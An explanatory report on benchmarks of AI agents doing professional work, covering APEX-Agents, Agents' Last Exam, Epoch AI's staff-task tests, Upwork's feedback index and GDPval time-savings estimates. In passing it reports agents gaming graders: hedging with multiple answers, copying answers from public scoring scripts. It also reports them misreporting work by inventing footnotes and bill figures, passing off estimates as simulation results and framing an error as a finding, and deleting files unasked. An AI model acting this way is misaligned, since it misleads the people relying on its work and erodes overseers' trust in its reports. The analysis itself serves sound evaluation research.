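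In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to reply with a message. The other 58 require a new or edited document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the three best agents in January scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower on those. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether an agent can find and work out the right answer, and is weaker evidence of whether it can produce a finished contract or slide deck.

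Experts who hadn't worked on the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, and the average estimate for those tasks was 1.70 hours, or 24% too high. The paper gives the error as 33%, apparently because it uses the average estimate for all 480 tasks. It doesn't report how often these experts' answers would have passed, so the models' scores can't be compared with a human score.

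### A price-to-earnings ratio and its rubric

In one of the shortest tasks, the agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the consumer health company Kenvue (KVUE) to two decimal places. It must use the share price implied by a valuation model in the files and diluted earnings per share from the annual financials dated December 23, 2025.

Suppose the valuation model implies a price of $21.00 and diluted earnings are $0.70 per share:

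price-to-earnings ratio = 21.00 / 0.70 = 30.00

The rubric could then have one criterion, "States that the P/E ratio is 30.00". An agent that used a market price of $17.50 instead would answer 25.00 and fail. An agent that used basic earnings of $0.71 would answer 29.58 and also fail. The task is difficult because the agent must find the right two numbers among more than a hundred files.

Each rubric has 1 to 10 criteria, about four on average, and each criterion covers something essential to the answer. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met based on the agent's answer and any changed files, but not the steps the agent took. The agent passes only if it meets every criterion. The main score, Pass@1, is the chance that an agent passes a randomly chosen task in a single attempt.

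In January, each agent attempted every task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of its attempts. It passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 11.0% all eight times.

### Tasks made harder for AI

While writing tasks, the experts could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make them harder. In its launch announcement, Mercor (2026) said its approach had helped identify cases where current models don't perform reliably. Such cases are useful to AI developers, but they lower the first scores. The paper doesn't report how the models did on the tasks before the revisions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

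Some of the effect would disappear even without better models. An agent that passes a task only sometimes may happen to fail when the expert tests it. If the expert keeps the task because of that failure, the same agent may well pass it later.

Selecting tasks this way can also distort the ranking. The three models that the experts used all scored about 18% in January. The experts had not used the top two models, Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%). Flash even beat Gemini 3 Pro, although Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper model. But Flash also used about eight times as many tokens per task, and Grok 4, which the experts hadn't used either, scored only 15.2%. The pattern suggests that task selection affected the ranking, but it could have other causes.

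Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* gives a similar warning about HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of conversations with clinicians. OpenAI chose the examples to be hard for its own models, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less fair.

### From 24% to 84%

The table shows the top score at four points in 2026.

| Published | Tasks | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
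| January | Original 480 | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February | Original 480 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
| September | Revised 240 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| November | Revised 240 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

Mercor revised the benchmark after discovering in early July that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to the same question. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. In the Kenvue task, an agent could give two ratios, 30.00 using the implied price and 25.00 using the market price. This reply meets the criterion because it includes the right number, but the banker still doesn't know which one to use. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this.

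Some of the hedging was reasonable. For example, an agent might give both the mean and the median if a task didn't specify which to use. For version 1.1, Mercor kept 80 tasks per profession and had experts check that each has a single correct answer. Where a preference was missing, Mercor added it to an email or another file in the world. The new judge gives no credit for hedged answers, and the instructions include a warning about this. Some older models still score more than 20 points lower than they would with a judge that ignores hedging.

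Agents now have to look for these preferences in emails and messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%. Sol's scores improved significantly when it did search. A low score can therefore reflect a failure to search as much as a lack of financial or legal knowledge.

The clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the 30% from February and the 68.6% from September are not comparable. The rise from September to November is more informative because the tasks stayed the same. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* has the newest figures, 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 80.1% for Fable 5.2. The page doesn't label these as pass rates, but their margins of error, between four and five points, are about right for pass rates on 240 tasks. With margins that wide, the order of the top three could be due to chance.

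In early September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed top scores of 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in investment banking on the original tasks. It ranked models by the average share of criteria met, so these scores may include partial credit.

Training on similar tasks could explain part of the increase. Mercor forbids training on the revised tasks, but anyone who accepts its terms can download them along with the answers. Mercor also licenses more than 50,000 other tasks, built by the same network of experts, for AI developers to train on.

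Gemini 4 Argon's score on a different legal test is a reason for caution. On Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, it had the highest score on Mercor's list, but that score was only 27.4%. The tasks require finished work such as memos and contracts with marked changes, which gives an agent many more chances to miss something.

### Whether the tools held the models back

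Brand and Burnham suspected that the original scaffold made models look weaker than they were. They counted 79 tools, some for jobs as small as editing the footer of a document, while the APEX-Agents paper counts 63 in the standard applications. Many of these tools wrap Python libraries that models already know how to use, so a model has to learn a new way of doing something familiar. The model also has to add each tool to its working set before using it. Brand and Burnham expected models to do better with a coding scaffold such as Claude Code.

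Mercor's usage figures support the complaint about managing tools. Across all agents, about a quarter of the calls to the ten most-used tools were for adding or inspecting other tools.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on all 480 original tasks. They gave agents a fixed set of application tools, a command line for writing and running their own code, or both.

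| Tools available | Claude Opus 4.8 pass rate | GPT-5.5 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application tools only | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Command line only | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Both | 29.8% | 29.6% |

Agents did better when they could write their own code, and with the command line alone they used a little over half as many tokens as with the application tools. That supports Brand and Burnham's general point. However, agents in Mercor's original tests could run code alongside the other tools. The last row is the closest match to that setup, and there the extra tools did no clear harm. But Mak and colleagues used a later version with only 20 application tools, so their results can't show how much the larger original set hindered the models.

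With every set of tools, agents mostly failed because they overlooked a requirement, misapplied a professional rule, or got a number or format wrong, so the scaffold doesn't seem to be the main cause.

Mercor doesn't appear to have replied to Brand and Burnham directly. But it has made the scaffold easier to use, and version 1.1 includes nearly all the software packages models commonly try to use. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* warns that results from different revisions of the agent software may not be comparable.

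### How Agents' Last Exam makes work checkable

Agents' Last Exam has nearly 1,500 tasks in 55 fields, from radiology to game development. To choose the fields, Sun and colleagues had a language model screen the 1,016 occupations in O*NET for digital work. They grouped the remaining occupations into 51 fields and added four newer fields that the official classification doesn't yet cover.

An expert typically submits a past project that took days or weeks, along with its input files, the software it needs, the expected deliverable and a proposal for checking the result. Engineers set up a virtual computer with the software installed, write the scoring code and try out the task. A committee then checks that the expert's answer is correct and that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient.

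In one task, the agent has to program a machine that cuts a metal part. A script first simulates the cutting. If the tool collides with something or gouges the part, the score is 0, however good the rest of the work is. Otherwise, the script compares points on the surface of the simulated part with the reference:

score = 0.70 × share of points within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share of points within 2.0 mm

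If 60% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2.0 mm, the agent scores 0.42 + 0.285 = 0.705. Most tasks similarly have a basic requirement that the agent must meet before it can earn credit for quality.

Code does all the grading for about 93% of the published workflows. The rest, mostly visual or creative work, need a model as judge, but Sun and colleagues ask it only narrow questions. In a task about rebuilding a game, for example, the judge checks for an orange circle in the corner of the game window, which shows that the agent used the required program. Sun and colleagues reject any task that could be graded only by asking a model whether the result looks right.

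### Pass rate and mean score

The pass rate is the share of tasks on which an agent gets full credit. The mean score is the agent's average score across all tasks, including partial credit. The table shows both for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the best setup in June 2026, with runs of up to five hours each.

| Difficulty tier | Tasks | Contents | Pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Work that current agents can partly do | 38.1% | 64.7% |
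| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from each field | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest work | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Its overall pass rate was 24.0% on 152 different tasks, a few of which belong to more than one tier. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, reported a rate of roughly 26% in an article.

The tiers depend partly on how well agents had already done. Sun and colleagues describe the Last-Exam tier as the hardest workflows, on which most agents pass nothing. No agent passed more than one of its 38 tasks. Scores near zero on this tier are partly a result of how the tasks were sorted, like the low first scores on APEX-Agents.

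A mean score can make work look more useful than it is. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to simulate how molten plastic fills a mold and report the resulting pressures, forces and times. It set up the simulation correctly but reported some estimates in place of simulation results. The work scored 0.476, but a manufacturer about to pay for a mold could not rely on the report and might be worse off than with no report.

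In another task, the same model had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score and a digital music file. It delivered the music file, but there was no sign of the printed score or a required screenshot, so it got 0, even though a client might have found the music file useful. Partial credit depends on how the task's scoring code treats missing pieces, and only loosely on how useful the work would be.

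### How much of the rise to 46% is comparable

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the current leaderboard, covers 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, with a pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4%. Three other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have results on both v1.1 and the first version. The first-version result for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), and the other two come from Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard.

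| Model | Pass rate, first version | Pass rate, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | No result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No result | 45.9% |

Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Opus 5.5 scored 5 points higher on version 1.1 than on the earlier version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on both, even though it ran at a higher reasoning setting on version 1.1, so the new version isn't easier for every model.

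These overlapping results allow a rough breakdown of the 22-point rise. Most of it, 14 points, is the increase in the top pass rate on the original tasks, from GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.5. Another 5 points come from Opus 5.5 scoring higher on version 1.1 than on the first version. The last 2.5 points are Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5, a difference of only three tasks. Because the 5 points come from the same model on a different version, a fair estimate of the improvement is closer to 17 points than to 22.

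The models also ran in different scaffolds. Gemini 4 Carbon used ALE-Claw, the benchmark's own scaffold, while Opus 5.5 used Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra used Codex. In June, Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of the tasks when it ran in the coding tool Cursor but only 13.2% in Claude Code, a much larger gap than the one between the current top models.

The 122 tasks cover 55 fields, an average of only about two per field. Law has two in total. The overall pass rate gives some idea of how broadly capable an agent is, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the agent could do a particular job.

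### What rubrics and checks gain and lose

Low cost is a major advantage of scoring work against rubrics and checks. Running GPT-5.5 in Codex on all three tiers of Agents' Last Exam cost about $570, and scripts that cost almost nothing to rerun did most of the grading. In GDPval, paying people to grade one model would cost at least $79,000. For the first APEX-Agents results, the judge model graded 30,720 attempts, which would take a person about 15 years of full-time work at an hour per attempt.

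Rubrics and scripts also make factual errors easier to catch. A grader might overlook a wrong share price on page 12 of a report, but is much less likely to if a criterion gives the correct price. Researchers can also regrade saved work when they find a mistake in the criteria. Experts who tried out 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks found minor problems with the request, rubric or other details in 10% of them.

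But when an agent has to meet every criterion, its score depends heavily on how many criteria the expert wrote. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass a task with 4 criteria 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but a task with 20 criteria only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Two experts could split the same work into 4 criteria or 20, so the difference between a pass rate of 84% on one benchmark and 27% on another may partly reflect how many criteria the experts wrote.

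Work can also meet every criterion and still be unacceptable. In 36 of the January runs on APEX-Agents, agents deleted files, though no task had asked them to. A rubric that lists only what the answer must contain cannot penalize this, so an agent that gave the right ratio could still pass after deleting a client's contract in the same run. A memo could also contain every required point and be too badly organized to send. The Remote Labor Index gave up on rubrics for similar reasons. The problem is smallest for questions like the Kenvue ratio, where the client wants little more than a single number, and largest for design and writing.

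Agents can also try to pass automatic checks without doing the work. While preparing tests on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, Mak and colleagues found some agents copying answers from the benchmark's public scoring scripts. Others read the files that controlled the simulated coworkers instead of messaging the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the final runs. Agents' Last Exam keeps its reference answers in a folder that agents can't open. Solutions to its public tasks could still end up in later models' training data, so Sun and colleagues plan to replace those tasks with private ones over time.

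## Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work

Epoch AI also grades agents against rubrics, but it takes the tasks from its own staff's work and holds the agents to the standard it sets for employees. Its staff study trends in AI and publish articles, charts and interactive tools. In February 2026, AI agents failed all three tasks that one of its researchers gave them from his own job. A larger test that October, the Epoch Automation Reports, had 11 tasks. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch AI would not have used their work without changes.

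### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Anson Ho, the researcher who ran the February test, chose tasks that were important in his work and that he expected to be difficult for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get something usable. In his article for Epoch AI, Ho says he could have done much more to improve the results but wanted to test AI the way he ordinarily used it.

| Task | Agent | Result | Ho's forecast for success on the first try |
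|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | Claude Code | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey data | Claude Opus 4.5 | A readable article with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% by the end of 2026, 50% by late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Claude in Chrome, then ChatGPT Atlas | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by mid-2028 |

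The economic model, called GATE, simulates how AI automation could affect growth and has more than forty parameters. Claude Code could read the paper and use the original website, and Ho told it which graphs to make. Its version looked good, but the growth figures were far below the original's. They also moved strangely, with growth in world output starting at 5–6% a year, falling to 3% as automation increased, and returning to 5–6% near full automation. A visitor who didn't know GATE might not have noticed anything wrong.

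Claude's first draft of the article had no graphs or links and skipped some of the survey questions. It also explained why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark, but Ho could find no support for the explanation. After two rounds of comments from Ho, Claude had added the graphs and links but introduced new faults, and Ho decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

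Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying and formatting. Claude couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it scrolled through the article and read it one screenshot at a time. Atlas copied the main text into the newsletter platform Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

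This last failure may have become outdated the fastest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The models play by clicking on the screen, so finding and clicking the right button is probably much less of an obstacle than it was in February, though this doesn't prove that they can handle footnotes in Substack.

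### Eleven tasks and a new hire's context

For the October test, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham used tasks from five areas of Epoch AI's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. They gave each of the six models its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model tried each task once, without human help, for a total of 66 attempts.

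The October tasks required models to work out what mattered from documents and past examples, as a new hire at Epoch AI has to. In GDPval, by contrast, agents get only relevant files.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place. They and the other closed-weight models, whose weights are not public, did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples, design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

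### A chart that passed and a graphic that failed

The 65% excludes the clearest success, which was making a basic chart. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work.

The same model failed when it had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style. It received many examples of that style but crammed so much information into the graph that readers would have had trouble finding the point. An Epoch AI designer who did the same task made a clean, simple chart.

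A basic chart mostly requires the right data in a suitable format, and the person asking for it has often decided what it should show. A designer also has to decide what to leave out. The examples are finished graphics, so they don't show what the designers cut, which may partly explain why the examples didn't help Fable 5.1 enough.

Removing the chart task makes the results look somewhat worse. If it had stayed as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have risen from 65% to about 68%. More importantly, the model would have finished one task out of 12.

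### An experiment that measured its own mistake

GPT-6 Astra's worst reported error came in a research design task. According to Hong and colleagues, models are good at suggesting promising research directions but have more trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In this task, GPT-6 Astra evaluated other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study.

An experimenter has to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce. Many models reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning counts toward the budget, so a model can run out of tokens before it answers if the limit is too low. GPT-6 Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer.

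A made-up example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model would answer 70% of the questions correctly with enough tokens, and 22% of its runs are cut off at random. If the experimenter counts the empty runs as wrong, the measured accuracy is:

0.78 × 70% = 55%

In practice, the cutoffs probably wouldn't be random, because harder questions tend to need more reasoning. The experiment would then exaggerate how badly models do on hard questions in particular.

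The low limit was an ordinary mistake of the kind pilots are partly meant to catch. A careful researcher would have looked at the empty answers, raised the limit and rerun the experiment. GPT-6 Astra instead presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it, and a full study based on the pilot would have wasted money on the wrong question.

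### What meeting 65% of a rubric means

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% on a rubric doesn't mean an agent is 65% of the way to automation, in either working time or difficulty. An agent gets that score by meeting 13 of 20 items. The seven it misses could be small formatting faults that an editor fixes in a few minutes, or they could include a broken experiment that makes the other 13 worthless. The items it meets may also be the easy ones.

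Epoch AI would accept a task as automated only with a score of 100%. Hong and colleagues say that all of the work would have been rejected or revised if an employee had handed it in. Some of it could still have been useful as a draft, but somebody would have had to find and fix each mistake. This can fail to save time. Ho writes that after about forty comments he still preferred to start over.

The number of usable results can stay near zero for a long time while the average score rises. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

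| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real rubric items aren't independent or equally hard, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show how finished work could go from rare to common while an already high average score rises by only a few points.

Hong and colleagues think this could help explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. They expect the impact to grow as models reach 100% on more tasks and people hand those tasks over to them. The chart task is an early but modest example, since Epoch AI has only partly automated that step.

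### Newer models in November

Epoch AI tested six models again in November, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.1 had scored 166. Fable 5.2 also more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index, which includes freelance design and media projects, but it still fell short of what Epoch AI expects from its staff.

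These results also fit Ho's forecasts from February, when he gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each of his tasks by the end of the year. They don't test the forecasts directly, because the later tests used different tasks. Ho had also commented on Claude's drafts, whereas the models in October worked without help.

### How much one office can show

Ho argues that most benchmarks cover work that is easy to measure. A benchmark has to be quick to run and grade, he says, so its builders choose clean tasks with clear answers. This explanation fits APEX-Agents better than GDPval, which is slow to grade. GDPval's tasks are probably clean because experts wrote them for the test and revised them after several reviews.

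Testing AI at one's own workplace avoids much of that preparation, since the tasks, files and standards already exist. It can also be very cheap. Ho's own test took him a few hours at most, while he estimates that the expert time for GDPval's 1,320 tasks, at seven hours each and $75 an hour, would have cost about $700,000 before any reviewing.

Graders who do the work as part of their job can also spot errors that an outsider would miss. Ho recognized the wrong growth figures because he knew what GATE normally predicts. Someone who designs graphics for Epoch AI knows which details its readers need, whereas an outside grader might have been impressed by the amount of information in Fable 5.1's graph.

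Epoch AI's staff probably know when they are grading an AI, especially if they remember how a colleague did the same task. They might look harder for mistakes or be reluctant to conclude that software can do their job. A rubric leaves less room for such bias than an overall impression does, but graders still have to decide, for example, whether a chart is too cluttered. GDPval at least doesn't tell its graders which deliverable is the AI's.

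The 100% standard may also be stricter than it sounds. Ho writes that he usually gets many helpful comments on his own drafts, and a new employee would expect to ask questions and make revisions. The models had to meet the standard for finished work in one attempt without help, which some employees' first drafts would probably fail to do too. GDPval avoids this problem by comparing the AI's work with what a professional delivered, including any flaws.

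Eleven tasks are also too few to estimate an agent's success rate. If Fable 5.1 could finish 17.9% of such tasks, its success rate on the Remote Labor Index, it would still fail all 11 about one time in nine. The results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how much of Epoch AI's work they could do.

Epoch AI is also an unusual employer. It publishes much of its work online, so a model could find an earlier answer or have learned it in training. Ho took some precautions, such as telling Claude to read only the newsletter articles he had chosen as examples. The code for GATE was private. Epoch AI's employees also know a lot about AI, and Ho thinks he uses it more than 99% of people do. But he says some programmers have far more elaborate setups and might get better results from the same models.

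Results from one research group are weak evidence about a law firm or a hospital. Ho therefore suggests that people in other fields pick three tasks they do regularly, let AI attempt them, and record what goes wrong and when they expect AI to succeed. A writer at the technology newsletter Platformer tried something similar with an agent that took assignments from an editor and wrote the writer's usual section. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* says the experiment went pretty well, though the writer kept the job. About six months later, the writer tested Claude Fable 5 on the boss's work.

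Even a perfect score on such tasks wouldn't necessarily mean that AI could replace the person who does them. Epoch AI's staff usually prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude became better at this, Ho expects that the staff would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, a different skill that a test of question writing wouldn't cover.

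## People and AI agents completing jobs together

A test of full autonomy gives a zero to both an empty file and a good report with one wrong figure, even though the report is much more useful to the person who needs it. If the job takes ten hours by hand and the agent's draft takes one hour to check and correct, the agent has saved nine hours of work, but the Remote Labor Index would still count the project as a failure.

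The share of failures that come this close varies a lot. Experts rated nearly half of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval as acceptable. But the most common faults Scale Labs lists for the Remote Labor Index are amateurish quality and missing pieces, which usually need more than a small correction. A draft can also be easier to rewrite than to fix, as Epoch AI's researcher found with Claude's article.

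### Upwork's test with expert feedback

In November 2025, Upwork published the Human+Agent Productivity Index, a test in which agents attempted past jobs from its marketplace and expert freelancers told them what was wrong with the results. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The test has 322 jobs, all with a fixed price and a single delivery. Freelancers checked that each job post contained everything needed and no personal information. For each job, an expert then wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria, labeled critical, important, optional or "pitfall" (something to avoid). An agent completes a job only if it meets every critical and important criterion.

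According to its press release (2025), Upwork deliberately chose simple jobs where agents had a reasonable chance of success, and jobs like these make up less than 6% of the value of work on its marketplace. Upwork's page on the index says 90% of the budgets were between $10 and $200. One sample job was to create five or six screens for a booking app, and another was to translate a web page about airport parking into Italian.

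When an agent failed, an expert marked each criterion as passed or failed and explained why. The agent then received its earlier work and the comments, and tried again. The experts didn't edit the files, so an expert who noticed a wrong phone number had to describe the mistake instead of fixing it.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
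| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 45 |

Upwork advertised a gain of "up to 70%" from an expert's help. That is GPT-5's relative improvement, from 19.6% of the jobs completed without help to 33.5% with it, or 14 percentage points. Upwork had picked these jobs for being easy, and GPT-5 still failed two thirds of them with an expert's help.

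The next table breaks the results down by category. The job counts for software and admin support are inferred from the percentages.

| Category | Jobs | Claude alone | Claude with feedback | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software | 19 | 68% | 84% | 53% | 63% |
| Data science | 14 | 64% | 93% | 50% | 57% |
| Engineering and architecture | 91 | 56% | 60% | 30% | 51% |
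| Writing | 43 | 51% | 61% | 14% | 31% |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32% | 47% | 7% | 24% |
| Accounting and consulting | 51 | 31% | 42% | 21% | 31% |
| Admin support | 33 | 21% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Translation | 12 | 17% | 33% | 8% | 17% |

Claude's seemingly large jump in data science is a difference of only four jobs. Engineering, the largest category, accounts for 19 of GPT-5's 45 extra jobs.

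### Whether the feedback caused the gain

Yi and colleagues didn't give the agents a second attempt without feedback, so nobody knows how many of the extra jobs the agents would have completed without it. Only failed jobs got another try, so the completion rate could rise but not fall. If graders were inconsistent, some work would have passed the second time for that reason alone. They report no inter-rater agreement, which would show how large this effect might be.

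The rubrics can also require details that the job listing doesn't give. In one sample job, a client wants a medical blog post and promises to send the topic later, but the rubric requires a specific title about obesity and several mentions of a particular doctor. The rubric's author may have copied these details from a finished post. An agent could learn them only from the rubric or the feedback. In the paper's outline of the procedure, agents receive the rubric with the job, but a freelancer answering the listing would not have had it.

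Other choices in the study's design limited the agents. The agents had no web access, although one sample job is to copy a directory of bank branches from a website. They also used a minimal scaffold, and Yi and colleagues warn that the results don't represent agents with better tools.

Upwork runs a freelance marketplace, so it benefits from a finding that agents need experts. In its announcement, Upwork says that the results validate its "core thesis" about people and AI. The company is also building Uma, an AI system that would divide clients' projects between freelancers and agents. But Upwork does say that the jobs were simple, and choosing easy jobs would tend to make agents look better when working alone.

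### What the experts' time bought

VentureBeat reports that the experts spent an average of 20 minutes on each round of feedback. GPT-5 completed 19% of the jobs it retried, so each extra job took much more of the experts' time than that:

20 minutes / 0.19 = 105 minutes

The figure for Claude, which completed 23.3% of its retries, is 86 minutes. Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that the time a person spends working with an agent is "orders of magnitude" different from the time needed to do the job alone. But Upwork reports how long the contracts lasted and not how many hours the freelancers worked. For agents to save even nine tenths of a person's time on the jobs they completed only after feedback, each job would have had to take a person working alone over 17 hours, which seems unlikely at these prices.

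Yi and colleagues suggest a way to decide whether feedback is worth paying for. It is worthwhile when the finished job is worth more than this amount:

break-even value = extra cost / extra chance of success

If an expert charges $30 an hour, 20 minutes of feedback costs $10. With a 19% chance of rescuing the job, the feedback breaks even when the job is worth about $53. On these assumptions, it makes sense to pay for feedback on a $200 job but not on a $10 one.

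### GDPval's formula for reviewing and redoing work

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional could save with AI, but they calculated the answer from GDPval's results instead of watching people work. In their simplest scenario, the professional gives the task to the model and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the professional does the whole task by hand:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

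Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time the professional spends on review, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109, w is 0.39 and H is 404:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

speed-up = 404 / 360 = 1.12

GPT-5 produces a deliverable 90 times as fast as a professional, but a professional who uses it takes 360 minutes to finish, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. Most of that time goes into redoing work the professional rejected, and most of the rest goes into reviewing GPT-5's output.

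AI saves time only if the expected time is less than H. Rearranging the formula gives the win rate a model needs:

w > (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 = 0.28

GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5% is well below the level needed to save time. A professional who tried it first would take longer than one who never used it, with a speed-up of 0.87. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a win rate of 29.1%, barely breaks even.

With a perfect model, nobody would have to redo anything, but somebody would still have to review the work:

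404 / 113.5 = 3.6

So a perfect model would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% would make the professional about 2.3 times as fast, if the model and review times stayed the same. Halving the review time would then raise this to 3.4 times, almost as much as making the model perfect.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps requesting new versions until one is good enough. This takes (M + R) / w, or about 291 minutes with GPT-5, for a speed-up of 1.39. The calculation assumes every version has the same chance of success. In practice, the professional's comments might improve the next version, but a model that fails a task once may keep failing because it is bad at that task.

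### What the formula leaves out

Like full-autonomy tests, the formula simplifies by treating every rejected draft as worthless. GDPval's severity ratings imply that only about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unusable or worse. If a professional redid only those, the expected time would be 186 minutes and the speed-up about 2.2. However, the client would often get weaker work than the professional's own, and the professional would need to recognize which drafts were usable.

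Other simplifications make AI look better than it should. GDPval's models won less often on long tasks, so the tasks a professional has to redo are longer than average. The formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average task time, so it underestimates the rework. The value of w also appears to include ties, although Patwardhan and colleagues define it as the share of comparisons the model wins. Counting only GPT-5's outright wins would reduce the speed-up to 1.08.

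The review time comes from graders, whose job was to compare deliverables. Someone checking a spreadsheet before sending it to a client might spend longer. But a professional who uses the same model every day would learn where it tends to make mistakes.

The largest omission is probably the cost of errors that the reviewer misses. By the formula, GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the reviewer overlooks an error that later takes 40 hours to put right. The expected cost is:

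0.02 × 2,400 minutes = 48 minutes

That cancels the whole saving. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic mistakes. They also leave out mistakes in the professional's own work and the time a supervisor would spend checking it, so the comparison is biased both for and against AI.

### How people and agents carry out the same tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks, such as analyzing data, writing reports and designing a logo. They hired three freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and let them use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two models.

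On tasks that both completed, agents took 88% less time than people. They were also far cheaper. The average cost per task was $24.79 for freelancers and $2.39 for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

People and agents went through mostly the same steps in the same order, but used different tools. The freelancers worked in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, where they could see the result as they built it. Agents wrote code for nearly everything, even design. A person building a slide notices overlapping text immediately, but a script produces the whole slide before anyone can look at it, so when people and agents share work, more of the checking has to happen at the end.

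Some of the agents' mistakes were also hard to notice. One agent was asked to enter data from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, but it couldn't read the bills and made up plausible numbers without mentioning it. A reviewer who didn't open the original bills would see a complete spreadsheet. Another agent failed to read the company reports it had been given and looked for reports online instead.

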